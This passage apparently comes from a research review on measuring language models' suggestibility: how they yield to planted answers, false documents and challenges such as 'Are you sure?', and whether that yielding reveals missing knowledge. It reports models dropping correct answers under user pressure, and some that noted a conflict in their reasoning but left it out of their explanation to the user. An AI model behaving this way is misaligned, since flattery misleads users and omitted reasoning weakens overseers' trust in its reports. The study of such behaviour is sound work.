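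A high persuasion score also doesn't always mean that the model adopted the suggested answer. Du and colleagues checked this with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. For 59% of their open question types, contexts whose suggested answer the model adopted had significantly higher scores than contexts whose answer it did not adopt. This held for only 34% of yes-or-no question types.

### Early evidence from familiar and invented names

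Du and colleagues used these scores to test whether models are easier to sway about things they have not encountered. They took 122 kinds of fact, such as a country's capital or a person's university, from the YAGO database. For each kind, they collected 50 real names and had GPT-4 invent 50 more. They wrote 600 contexts, including plain, emphatic and negative statements, and asked both open and yes-or-no questions.

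In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real names had significantly lower susceptibility than invented ones on 73 of the 122 types of open question and 61 of the 122 types of yes-or-no question. The difference generally grew with model size, and the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, showed no significant difference on any type. One would expect this if training gives larger models firmer answers about real things. However, the result holds for only some question types and compares averages over groups of names, so it does not show that a tester could identify one unknown name from its score.

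The score also includes responses to many contexts that make no false claim about the name in question. Only six of the 600 contexts mentioned any given name, and two of those six were negative. An invented name's high score may therefore reflect how far unrelated text moves the model's answers, which is a different weakness from yielding to a user who suggests a specific wrong answer.

The researchers then looked at how often each real name appeared near its correct answer in the model's training data. Pairs that appeared together more often tended to have lower susceptibility, but the rank correlation was only −0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfectly inverse one. The main pattern was that the upper end of the scores fell as frequency rose. Rare pairs had scores across a wide range, while very frequent pairs rarely had high ones.

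The odds formula suggests why. When a fact appeared many times in training, the model usually gives the answer a large lead, so most contexts cannot move it far. A rare fact can get a high score but may not. The model may have stored the fact anyway, as Gemini 3 Pro had for most of the obscure facts in the study by Calderon and colleagues. It may also give a wrong answer a large lead, or give no answer a large lead and still be little affected by the contexts. High susceptibility is therefore some evidence that a fact is unfamiliar to the model, but low susceptibility is poor evidence that the model has learned it. Part of the ceiling could also come from sampling. If the experiment included fewer frequent pairs than rare ones, it had fewer chances to find a high score among the frequent pairs.

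Fouilhé and colleagues looked for a similar effect of frequency in 31 models, using the prompts about capitals and a general measure of how common each country's name is. In 17 of them, the model still preferred the true capital after the false statement clearly more often when the country's name was common. The effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The researchers suggest that these two models may have seen enough data to store even rare facts firmly, or that the measure does not match their training data. A simpler explanation is that the planted statement was too strong. With the same question format, the two models preferred the true capital on only 0.0% and 2.1% of prompts, which is too rarely for frequency to make much difference.

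## Planting an answer and offering rival claims

Two methods put an answer in the prompt without anyone endorsing it, so the model has no user opinion to defer to. The In-Context Learning Test measures whether the model copies the planted answer. DINCO measures whether the model also accepts rival answers that can't all be true.

### The In-Context Learning Test

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, wanted to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in ordinary text. A model that is unsure how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in" is missing a fact, so its uncertainty is epistemic. Uncertainty about what follows "Vänern is" can be aleatoric, because many continuations are acceptable.

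The test works as follows:

1. Give the model the text and note its most probable next tokens.
2. For each of these candidates, build a prompt that contains the text, the candidate and then the text again, with a marker for the start of a new document before each copy of the text.
3. Measure the entropy of the next token after the second copy.
4. Take the lowest of these entropies as the score.

A model that lacks the fact should take it from the first copy and repeat the candidate. When many continuations are acceptable, seeing one of them changes the model's predictions little. A low score therefore suggests missing knowledge. The table shows the calculation with invented probabilities.

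| Planted candidate | After "Vänern is the largest lake in" | After "Vänern is" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Sweden 40%, Finland 30%, Norway 30%: 1.57 bits | "a" 40%, "the" 30%, "located" 30%: 1.57 bits |
| First | Sweden 90%, others 5% each: 0.57 bits | "a" 50%, others 25% each: 1.50 bits |
| Second | Finland 80%, others 10% each: 0.92 bits | "the" 50%, others 25% each: 1.50 bits |
| Third | Norway 80%, others 10% each: 0.92 bits | "located" 50%, others 25% each: 1.50 bits |
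| Score | 0.57 | 1.50 |

The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, because a wrong candidate can produce the lowest entropy just as well.

Ahdritz and colleagues first checked that a language model can learn to copy answers from its prompt selectively. They trained a model with about 100 million parameters on artificial questions made of bits, each with a one-bit answer. If the first bit of a question was 0, its answer was always the same, so the model could have memorised it. If the first bit was 1, the answer was random every time. The researchers then put a question and an answer in the prompt and asked the question again. On questions with a fixed answer, the model raised the probability of the answer in the prompt, correct or not. On the random questions, its probabilities did not change. This shows that selective copying is possible, but the first bit marked which kind of question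 it was, and ordinary text contains no such label.

For the test on real text, the researchers used a larger model to label the small model's uncertainty about each token. They counted the uncertainty as epistemic if the large model was almost certain about the token, and as aleatoric if the large model was uncertain too. They used Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended, so that the large model could not have memorised them.

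With LLaMA 7B as the small model, the AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.71, and with LLaMA 30B it was 0.61. The small model's original entropy gave only 0.52 to 0.56, but this baseline was bound to be poor because each comparison was limited to tokens within the same one-bit range of original entropy. Still, the result shows that copying carries some information about missing knowledge that entropy does not. The task was easier than real use in one respect, because the researchers left out tokens on which the large model was moderately certain.

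Some of the test's apparent mistakes may be due to wrong labels. One failure involved a biography that broke off in the middle of what looks like a man's date of death. The date has one right answer, but the large model was also uncertain about it, so the uncertainty was labeled aleatoric. Ahdritz and colleagues report that the test often failed in cases like this. If the small model copied a planted digit there, the test would have correctly detected a gap in its knowledge but been marked wrong.

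### How fragile the copying signal is

The marker between the two copies was crucial. With LLaMA 7B and 30B, the AUROC was 0.68 with the usual marker for the start of a document, 0.62 with only an end-of-document marker, and 0.56 with neither. Without a marker, the second copy looks like a continuation of the same document, and text that has started repeating usually keeps repeating. This can lead the model to copy whether or not it lacks a fact.

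The choice of planted token mattered less. Planting only the most probable candidate gave 0.65, and planting ten random tokens still gave 0.61. Part of the signal therefore seems to come from a general tendency to repeat the prompt in certain places, even when the planted text makes no sense as an answer.

The test failed on the Pythia models because they copied almost everything in the prompt. On Wikipedia text, its AUROC was 0.53 or 0.54, no better than that of the original entropy. The researchers suspect the copying comes from how Pythia's training data marked the boundaries between documents, but they did not establish this. Pythia models also readily accepted a false capital in the experiments by Fouilhé and colleagues.

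The test has a further problem with questions that have one definite answer. Ahdritz and colleagues scored only tokens on which the small model was already uncertain. When a model knows an answer, its entropy is near zero before anything is planted and may also be near zero afterwards. A tester who looked only at the lowest entropy could not distinguish this from a case where the model did not know the answer and copied the planted one. The fall in entropy would be a better score for questions, although it would still miss confident errors, where the entropy is already near zero.

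A model can also have low entropy after a planted answer even when it knows the correct one. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, sampled 15 answers to each question from three newer models, with and without a passage containing a plausible falsehood. On questions that a model mostly answered correctly without the passage and mostly got wrong with it, the model's uncertainty stayed low for the wrong answers. In one example, Qwen2.5 7B named Joe Biden as the US president. After reading that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it named Oliver Trump, with higher scores than for Biden.

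LLaMA and Pythia are old models that had only been pretrained, so these results are weak evidence of how current assistants would behave. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) pursues the same aim without planting answers. It estimates epistemic uncertainty by comparing a model's hidden activations with those of an ideally prompted model. Ahdritz and colleagues had already found that activations were the stronger signal, since simple classifiers trained on them reached an AUROC above 0.9 on much the same task. DINCO developed the use of suggestibility furthest.

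### Dividing confidence among rival claims

Wang and Stengel-Eskin built DINCO (Distractor-Normalized Coherence) to correct a model's stated confidence for suggestibility. The model answers a question, then judges its own answer and several rivals, each in a separate conversation that asks only whether that answer is correct. Its stated confidence in each answer is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

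Since at most one of the answers can be right, these confidences should add up to no more than 1. DINCO treats any excess as inflation caused by suggestibility. It assumes that the stated confidence f in a claim c is

f(c) = β × g(c)

where g(c) is the confidence the model would have had without the suggestion, and β is the inflation. The method's main assumption is that rival claims share the same β, because they draw on the same small area of knowledge. If the claims also cover every possibility, the values of g add up to 1. The total stated confidence is then equal to β, and dividing by it recovers g:

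adjusted confidence = f(c) / max(1, total stated confidence)

The 1 in the denominator stops the method from raising confidence when the total is low. A low total may only mean that the list of rivals did not include the right answer.

Suppose the model judges three possible birth years for Kang Ji-hwan. The table uses invented figures to compare equal and unequal inflation across the three years.

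| Birth year | Confidence without suggestion | Stated, equal inflation | Adjusted | Stated, unequal inflation | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 1985 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1990 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

The adjustment recovers the original confidences exactly when inflation is equal, but when inflation is unequal, it makes 1990 look twice as likely as 1980, although the model originally gave both the same confidence. The total is 1.50 in both cases, so the tester cannot use it to check the assumption of equal inflation. That assumption can't hold exactly when inflation is severe, because stated confidence cannot exceed 1. For example, suggestion cannot double an original confidence of 0.60.

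The result also depends on which rivals the tester includes. If the tester left out 1990 in the equal-inflation case, the total would be 0.90, the denominator would be 1, and 1980 would keep its inflated confidence of 0.60. Wang and Stengel-Eskin therefore look for rivals that the model is likely to produce, usually by searching for its most probable alternative answers.

Some of these alternatives mean the same thing or do not contradict the original answer. A separate small model estimates which claims imply or contradict each other, and DINCO reduces the weight of the overlapping ones:

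total = f(c₀) + Σ f(c) × u(c) × k(c)

Here c₀ is the model's answer and the sum runs over its rivals. The weight u(c) is about one half if two rivals mean the same thing, and k(c) is near zero if the rival c is compatible with the answer. Removing these weights from the adjusted confidence reduced the AUROC for Qwen3 8B from 0.85 to 0.78.

One question in the paper was what Carla kept in her cello case in the film *The Living Daylights*. Qwen3 8B answered "a gun" with a confidence of 1.00. It also gave 1.00 to a bomb and to a stash of drugs, 0.99 to a jar of pickles and 0.92 to a set of keys. Dividing by the weighted total of 5.91 reduced the confidence in "a gun" to 0.17. The expected answer was a machine gun, so the model was nearly right, but it probably did not know the answer, because it gave a jar of pickles almost the same confidence.

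The method has to ask about each candidate in a separate conversation. A model that sees all the candidates together can use arithmetic to make its confidences add up to 1, and the total is then uninformative. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tried asking for ten guesses and their probabilities in a single reply. This separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.79, lower than DINCO's for every model.

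### What the total confidence reveals

Before testing the full method, Wang and Stengel-Eskin checked whether total confidence is higher when the model lacks the answer, using wrong answers as a stand-in for missing knowledge. They had Qwen3 8B judge ten claims for each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions, so the total could range from 0 to 10.

A suggestible model should have higher totals on the questions it gets wrong than on those it gets right. A model that detects gaps in its knowledge should have totals near 0 on the questions it gets wrong and near 1 on those it gets right. If the model's errors are firm misconceptions, the totals should be similar for both sets of questions.

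Wrong answers had higher mean and median totals than right ones, as the suggestibility hypothesis predicts, and some of their totals were very high. But many other wrong answers had totals close to zero, which means the model rejected its own answer along with the rivals. Many right answers had totals above 1, perhaps because the model had guessed them. GPT-4.1 also had higher totals on wrong answers in SimpleQA, a set of harder factual questions.

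The total alone is a poor test score, because a model that does not know an answer may accept several claims or none. The adjusted confidence is low in both cases, since accepting every claim makes the denominator large, and rejecting every claim means the model has little confidence in its own answer. The adjusted confidence does not catch a firm misconception, where the model accepts its wrong answer and rejects the rivals, because the total is then close to 1, as it would be for a fact the model knows.

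### What DINCO adds to repeated sampling

The full method averages the adjusted confidence with the share of sampled answers that match the original answer. These two measures can differ because a model does not always accept the answers it tends to produce. Qwen3 8B's most likely answer was also the candidate it judged most likely to be correct on only 592 of the 1,000 questions.

The table gives the AUROC for ranking right answers above wrong ones. The first four rows are for TriviaQA and the rest for SimpleQA. DINCO used five rivals and five samples, while the adjusted confidence and repeated sampling each had a budget of ten. In the "text only" rows, the tester could not see the model's token probabilities.

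| Model | Stated confidence | Adjusted confidence | Repeated sampling | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.720 | 0.806 | 0.780 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.817 | 0.853 | 0.785 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.826 | 0.845 | 0.808 | 0.864 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.702 | 0.791 | 0.713 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.644 | 0.729 | 0.750 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.662 | 0.748 | 0.762 |
| GPT-4.1, text only | – | 0.607 | 0.750 | 0.605 |
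| Gemini 2.5 Flash, text only | – | 0.595 | 0.748 | 0.697 |

Dividing by the total improved the ranking for every model, which is good evidence that acceptance of rival claims carries information about errors. On TriviaQA, the adjusted confidence alone beat repeated sampling. Drawing more samples did not close the gap. With Qwen3 8B, 100 samples took 7.6 times as much computation as DINCO and still did worse.

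The improvement comes partly from breaking ties. Stated confidence was the same for both questions in a third of all TriviaQA pairs, mostly because the model was so often certain. DINCO gave both questions the same score in only 0.2% of pairs.

The case for rival claims is weaker on SimpleQA. Repeated sampling beat the adjusted confidence for both models. The probability of the model's own answer, which requires no rival claims, did slightly better than DINCO, scoring 0.80 for GPT-4.1 and 0.77 for Gemini. This probability is less useful for long answers because a model can word them in many ways.

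The method is poor at finding errors when the tester has only the model's text. The tester then has to ask the model to list rivals and state its confidence as a percentage, and the percentages can be almost meaningless. GPT-4.1 said that Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït had been Mufti of Tunisia for two years and was 100% confident. It was also 100% confident in one, three, four, six, seven, eight and nine years, and 80% confident in five and ten. The right answer was three. The adjustment cut the confidence in "two" to 0.10, but scores of this kind hardly separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Repeating the question works better with text alone, since sampling reached 0.75 for both models.

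DINCO still made these confidences better calibrated. With text alone, the average gap between Gemini's confidence and its success rate was 0.08, compared with 0.17 for repeated sampling. Dividing by a large total corrects overconfidence across all questions, even when it does little to identify wrong answers.

### Following a false document

Unlike either method, a document presents the planted answer as true. Many systems routinely give models documents found by a search. Researchers have used false documents to test whether a model's original confidence predicts which claims it will adopt from them.

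In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) gave six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news. For three of the models, they could also measure the probability the model assigned to its answer when it had no document. They then altered the answer in a relevant document and recorded the model's answer. The higher the original probability, the less often the model adopted the document's answer. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, so adoption fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points for each ten-point increase in the original probability.

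These slopes imply a modest signal. If the model gave its answers a probability of 0.9 on known questions and 0.1 on unknown ones, a slope of −0.45 would make adoption differ by 36 percentage points between the two groups, for an AUROC of 0.68. At a slope of −0.1, the difference would be 8 points and the AUROC 0.54.

The plausibility of the false answer also mattered. GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg, but the correct figure in the source was 30 mg. It switched to 45 mg when the document gave that figure, but kept 20 mg when the document said 3 mg or 300 mg. Rejecting 300 mg therefore hardly shows that the model knew the dose. *Task Matters* (2025) likewise found that models kept more of their own answers when the conflicting passage was less plausible.

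*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested newer models than *ClashEval* did. It used 450 facts, mostly about films, books and other creative works, grouped by how often people viewed the relevant Wikipedia pages. Some prompts put a false statement directly before the question. In others, the model answered the question first and saw the false statement in the next message. The table shows how often the models followed the false statement for the least-viewed and most-viewed thirds of the facts.

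| Model | Statement first, obscure | Statement first, well known | Own answer first, obscure | Own answer first, well known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

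When the statement came first, four of the five models followed it almost every time, however well known the fact. If obscure facts count as unknown and well-known ones as known, the AUROC for those four models is between 0.50 and 0.52. When the model had already answered, the AUROC rises to between 0.60 and 0.65 for every model except Gemini, which stays at 0.51. The earlier answer may have given the model something to compare with the statement. But the second message also began "New source disagrees", and that warning may explain some of the difference.

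Popularity is only a rough label for what a model knows. A third version used a more direct label, whether the model had originally answered correctly, and the result was weaker. In this version, a single message quoted the model's earlier answer and then gave the false statement. Llama followed the statement on 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. For GPT-5.5 the rates were 98.3% and 98.2%.

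Telling the models to use their own knowledge and ignore the document sharply reduced yielding, but the effect on the signal depended on the model. DeepSeek followed the statement on 76.5% of obscure facts and 39.4% of well-known ones, for an AUROC of 0.69. Claude followed it on only 11.8% and 0%, and its AUROC was 0.56 because it now rejected the statement on most of the obscure facts too. Each group had only about 33 facts, so these figures are rough, but they fit the odds formula, in which the best strength of suggestion differs from model to model.

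### Events after the training data ends

A model cannot have learned about events that happened after its training data was collected, so researchers can use an event's date, rather than the model's answers, to label it as unknown to the model. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) used 1,827 questions about events before the models' cutoff dates and 1,802 about later events. Without a passage, the models correctly answered at most 10% of the questions about the later events.

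Each question came with a realistic news passage that supported a false answer. A baseline prompt told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge and give the answer it believed. A second prompt, called Verify, told it to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then answer from the passage or abstain. The table shows how often the models adopted the false answer. It also gives AUROCs, calculated by treating later events as unknown and earlier ones as known.

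| Model | Baseline, earlier events | Baseline, later events | AUROC | Verify, earlier events | Verify, later events | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.0% | 0.75 | 74.8% | 91.2% | 0.58 |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 80.5% | 0.73 | 87.0% | 94.2% | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.9% | 93.4% | 0.57 | 86.8% | 89.0% | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 94.1% | 0.56 | 91.6% | 94.0% | 0.51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 88.8% | 0.54 | 86.8% | 76.9% | 0.45 |

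With the baseline prompt, GPT-5.1 and o4-mini yielded far more often on events they could not have learned about than on events they could have. This is some of the clearest evidence that yielding to a planted answer can reveal missing knowledge in fairly recent models. But the two sets of questions also differ in topic and difficulty, which could account for part of the gap.

The other models score low partly because the label counts every question about earlier events as known, although DeepSeek V3 could answer only 41% of them without a passage. Lai and Huang report that it adopted the false answer on 91.6% of the earlier questions it had failed to answer alone. Its overall adoption rate implies a rate of about 63% on the questions it had answered correctly, which gives an AUROC of about 0.64 for separating the two groups.

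The Verify instruction nearly eliminated the signal, even though it sounds like a request for more care. It gave the passage priority over the models' own knowledge, so they abandoned many answers they had been able to give. Llama often abstained on later events and so yielded less on the questions it did not know, which pushed its AUROC below 0.5.

The models could still give most of the correct answers they had abandoned. When a third prompt warned that the passage might be misleading and told the model to prefer its own knowledge, GPT-5.1 gave the right answer on 546 of the 552 questions where it had switched from a correct answer to the false one under Verify. Across the five models, the share of recovered answers ranged from 82.5% to 98.9%. Warnings had a similar but weaker effect on misled witnesses.

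The model's reasoning may help to distinguish these cases. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) found that models were much more likely to keep their own answer when their explanation to the user mentioned the conflict. The most common pattern was "silent adoption", in which a model followed the document without noting any conflict. A model with no answer of its own should behave this way, since the document has nothing to contradict. But Gemini and two openly available models often noted a conflict in their reasoning and left it out of the explanation. A tester who reads only the final reply would count some of those cases as missing knowledge, although the model had produced a competing answer before it yielded.

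## Challenging an answer the model has already given

A model usually receives a false document before it answers. In conversation, users more often respond to an answer by proposing a different one or expressing doubt. Experiments that imitate this resemble the second round of the Gudjonsson scale. Several also measured the model's uncertainty beforehand, so they can show whether the model is more likely to change answers it was uncertain about.

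### Offering a new option in a second turn

Guo and colleagues compared the entropy of a model's sampled answers with how often it switched to a wrong fifth option, a method they call MUSE (Measuring Uncertainty in Sycophancy Evaluation). The first stage measures entropy on questions with ten options. For the second stage, the tester keeps the right option and three random wrong ones, and takes the fifth option from the other six.

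They tested six openly available models on four sets of 631 to 921 questions, and GPT-5.4 on 300 questions from each set. The table shows how often the models switched to the new option. The first percentage in each cell is for questions where all the sampled answers agreed, and the second is for the rest.

| Model | Diagnosis | Treatment | Economics | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 37.1 / 50.5 | 32.2 / 43.1 | 13.5 / 40.9 | 22.8 / 33.6 |
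| Gemma 3 27B | 39.9 / 53.2 | 26.2 / 32.0 | 11.8 / 29.1 | 14.1 / 17.4 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 25.2 / 25.4 | 23.2 / 32.5 | 7.4 / 21.4 | 7.4 / 8.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 48.9 / 67.2 | 45.0 / 56.4 | 20.0 / 60.6 | 40.4 / 61.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 10.4 / 14.8 | 10.9 / 11.0 | 5.6 / 12.4 | 4.9 / 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9 / 48.2 | 24.3 / 54.5 | 7.0 / 77.2 | 10.0 / 53.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.6 / 18.1 | 9.8 / 16.3 | 5.5 / 21.9 | 13.9 / 29.9 |

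In 27 of the 28 comparisons, models switched more often when their sampled answers had disagreed, and in 17 the gap was at least ten percentage points. The size of the gap depended on both the model and the subject. GPT-5.4 had a gap of 16 points on business and almost none on diagnosis. Llama had by far the largest gap, on economics, but its samples disagreed on only about 4% of those questions, so its switching rate of 77.2% is based on roughly 35 questions.

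Averaged over the seven models, the gaps imply an AUROC of 0.64 on economics, 0.57 on business and 0.55 on each medical set. Dividing the questions into two groups loses some information, because a model counts as inconsistent even if only one answer in 100 differed. When Guo and colleagues fitted curves to the full range of entropy, the switch rates of Llama and Qwen on economics rose towards 100% as entropy approached 2 bits, the value for an even split between four options.

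Some of this rise would occur even if the suggestion had no influence, because an uncertain model's answers also vary by chance. Guo and colleagues had no control condition to measure how much of the rise was due to chance.

Guo and colleagues also varied how plausible the new option was. They ranked the wrong options by how often the model had chosen them in the first stage, then offered either the most or the least popular one. Models switched more often to the most popular option, whether or not their samples had agreed. When the samples agreed, random options had about the same effect as the least popular ones, because models rarely choose most of the ten options.

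In a further test, the user asked the model to consider the new option, said they believed it was correct, or attributed it to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. Models generally switched more as the apparent expertise rose. On economics questions, citing the experts made Mistral and Qwen switch more mainly where their samples had agreed, which would make yielding a worse sign of uncertainty. It affected GPT-5.4 mainly where its samples had disagreed, which would make yielding a better sign of uncertainty for that model.

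### Whether switching at zero entropy is "pure sycophancy"

When a model switches its answer even though all its sampled answers agreed, Guo and colleagues call this "pure sycophancy" and attribute it to the training that follows pretraining. They did not test that explanation by comparing base and tuned versions of the models. De Marez and colleagues made such a comparison and found that base versions gave way more often than tuned ones.

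The prompt in the main experiment also gives the model no user opinion to agree with. It presents "this alternative option" and asks for a decision. Yao and colleagues found that merely naming an option has a substantial effect, which could account for some of the switches.

A bigger problem is that the challenged answer may not be the one the model consistently gave. Suppose a model picks the same wrong option in all 100 samples. The four-option version includes only three of the nine wrong options, so two times in three it leaves out the model's answer. The model must then pick an option it has never chosen, and the new option offered in the challenge may be a better fit for it than that replacement. One time in nine, the new option is the answer the model gave 100 times, and returning to it counts as pure sycophancy.

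In the plausibility test, the tester always holds back the wrong option the model chose most often and then offers it. If all 100 samples were right, no wrong option was chosen more often than any other, so the ranking is meaningless. The extra "pure sycophancy" that Guo and colleagues found with popular options should therefore come from questions on which the model was consistently wrong and was then offered its own answer.

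The label is also misleading for a test of missing knowledge, because a model that is consistently wrong does not know the answer, and its switch correctly points to a gap. The zero-entropy rates mix these questions with ones the model knows. Deference probably still explains some of the switches, since Qwen switched on 48.9% of the consistent diagnosis questions and returning to an earlier favourite can account for at most 11 percentage points.

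*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses narrower definitions. "Unsupported yielding" means abandoning a correct answer when the user offers no new information, and "rational updating" means correcting a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. Moving from one wrong answer to another fits neither definition, although MUSE counts it as a switch.

### How confidence and a visible earlier answer affect changes of mind

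A model's first answer stays in the conversation, which may make the model less likely to change it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, separated this effect from the effect of the challenge. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city and measured its confidence from its token probabilities. A second prompt then gave Gemma another model's advice and stated accuracy. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree with Gemma's answer, disagree with it or give no advice. The second prompt either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx".

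When given opposing advice, Gemma changed its answer 85.0% of the time if the first answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time if it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when it received no advice. Showing the first answer also raised Gemma's confidence by about 0.21. This effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to a different model.

In a task that asked which of two numbers was even, the researchers replaced Gemma's answer with the wrong one. Gemma corrected it 74.5% of the time, so it was not simply copying the answer it was given.

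Gemma's confidence also had a strong effect. When its first answer was hidden and the opposing advice had modest accuracy, Gemma nearly always switched below a certain confidence and rarely switched above it. The table gives the confidence at which it switched half the time. Under the odds formula, the odds at that confidence equal the weight Gemma gave the advice, which can be compared with the weight the adviser's accuracy justified.

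| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence at which half the answers changed | Weight given | Weight justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.77 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 0.96 | 24 | 2.3 |

On two-option questions, advice that is right half the time provides no information, yet Gemma usually followed it unless its confidence in its own answer was above 77%. When the advice was 70% accurate, it overturned most answers that Gemma was less than 96% sure of. A test of missing knowledge needs a model that yields when its confidence is below a threshold and holds firm above it. Gemma does this, but its threshold is so high that it would also abandon many answers it knows.

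The model gave too much weight to advice that opposed its answer, but hardly any excess weight to advice that supported it. Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone would not produce this pattern, since a sycophantic model should also overvalue agreement. GPT-4o showed the same two biases, and o1-preview also kept its answer more often when that answer was visible.

These results suggest that a visible earlier answer can weaken an overly strong suggestion enough to make it a useful test. This may be why false statements separated obscure facts from well-known ones better in Jeripity Venkata's experiments when the model had answered first.

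### "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!"

Challenging an answer without suggesting another measures shift, the tendency to change an answer under pressure, rather than yielding to a leading prompt. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 maths and reasoning questions and followed each answer with "Are you sure?" in one conversation and "You are wrong!" in another. The table shows how many right answers the models abandoned and how many wrong ones they corrected.

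| Model | Right at first | Lost, "Are you sure?" | Lost, "You are wrong!" | Corrected, "Are you sure?" | Corrected, "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 (1%) | 14 (8%) | 7 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 (54%) | 30 (23%) | 6 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 (7%) | 93 (71%) | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 (8%) | 14 (19%) | 12 | 18 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about equally accurate but vulnerable to different kinds of challenge. GPT-5.2 abandoned more than half of its right answers in response to doubt, while Claude did so in response to flat contradiction.

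Saadat and Nemzer did not count changes from one wrong answer to another, so their results give only an upper limit on the AUROC for shift as a sign of error. Claude changed 71% of its right answers after "You are wrong!", so its AUROC would be only 0.65 even if it had also changed every wrong one. The limit for GPT-5.2 after "Are you sure?" is 0.73. For Gemini, the limit is above 0.95 with either challenge, so shift could be informative if it changed its wrong answers often enough.

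The researchers also asked the models to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 100. They added the rating if the answer was right, subtracted it if it was wrong, and averaged the results. Gemini scored highest, at 69.0. But a model with Gemini's accuracy would get exactly 69 by claiming 100% confidence every time, so the score does not show that Gemini was more confident when it was right.

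Naming a wrong answer often has more effect than expressing doubt. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, compared with 15% to 34% for explicit false claims. But the models most susceptible to one are not necessarily the most susceptible to the other. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked models for moral judgements and compared each challenge with an otherwise identical conversation without it. Across ten models, rankings by susceptibility to opposing opinions and to bare challenges had an average correlation of −0.01. GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38.1 percentage points more often after a fairly confident opinion, and 4.7 points more often after a mild challenge.

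Challenging a model without suggesting an answer seldom helps it find one it lacks. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) collected 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5 7B still answered wrongly after a second request. Repeating the request up to the fifth turn fixed two of them, and starting a new conversation fixed none. Supplying the right answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. Qwen thus accepted answers to questions where it seemed to have none of its own, which is the behavior the test relies on. When allowed to abstain, Qwen did so on 94% of these errors but also on 62% of the answers that had stayed right, so abstention distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.66.

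### Evidence from newer models

Huang and Zhang tested models as recent as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They asked each model for its verdict on 240 short moral stories, 21 times per story, then challenged its usual verdict. Across ten of the models, an opposing opinion had an effect 39.7 points larger on stories where the model was clearly undecided than on those where all 21 verdicts agreed. For a mild challenge, the difference was 36.5 points. Nine of the ten followed this pattern, and Claude Opus 5 did not change its verdict on either kind of story.

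Claude Sonnet 5 had one of the largest differences, with an effect of 91.7 points on ten undecided stories and 17.5 on the consistent ones. But there were so many more consistent stories that they still contributed about half of the total effect in the three models that opposing opinions affected most. Moral stories also have no agreed right answer, so these figures measure indecision rather than missing knowledge.

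Huang and Zhang therefore added arithmetic questions that required the model to track two counters through many rounds. After a mild challenge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones by 65.2 points, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.83. After an opposing opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones by 16.5 points, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.42. Sonnet did well largely because it redid the calculation when challenged. It had the method but had made a slip, so a changed answer here reveals an error the model can fix rather than a fact it never learned.

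The same study shows why a tester should challenge the model's usual answer. When Huang and Zhang put one of a model's less common verdicts into the conversation, an opposing opinion moved nine of the ten models back towards their usual verdict, with effects of 32.5 to 76.8 points. This happened almost regardless of the content of the user's message. A tester who samples only one first answer will sometimes get an unusual one, and then mistake the model's return to its usual answer for deference to the user.

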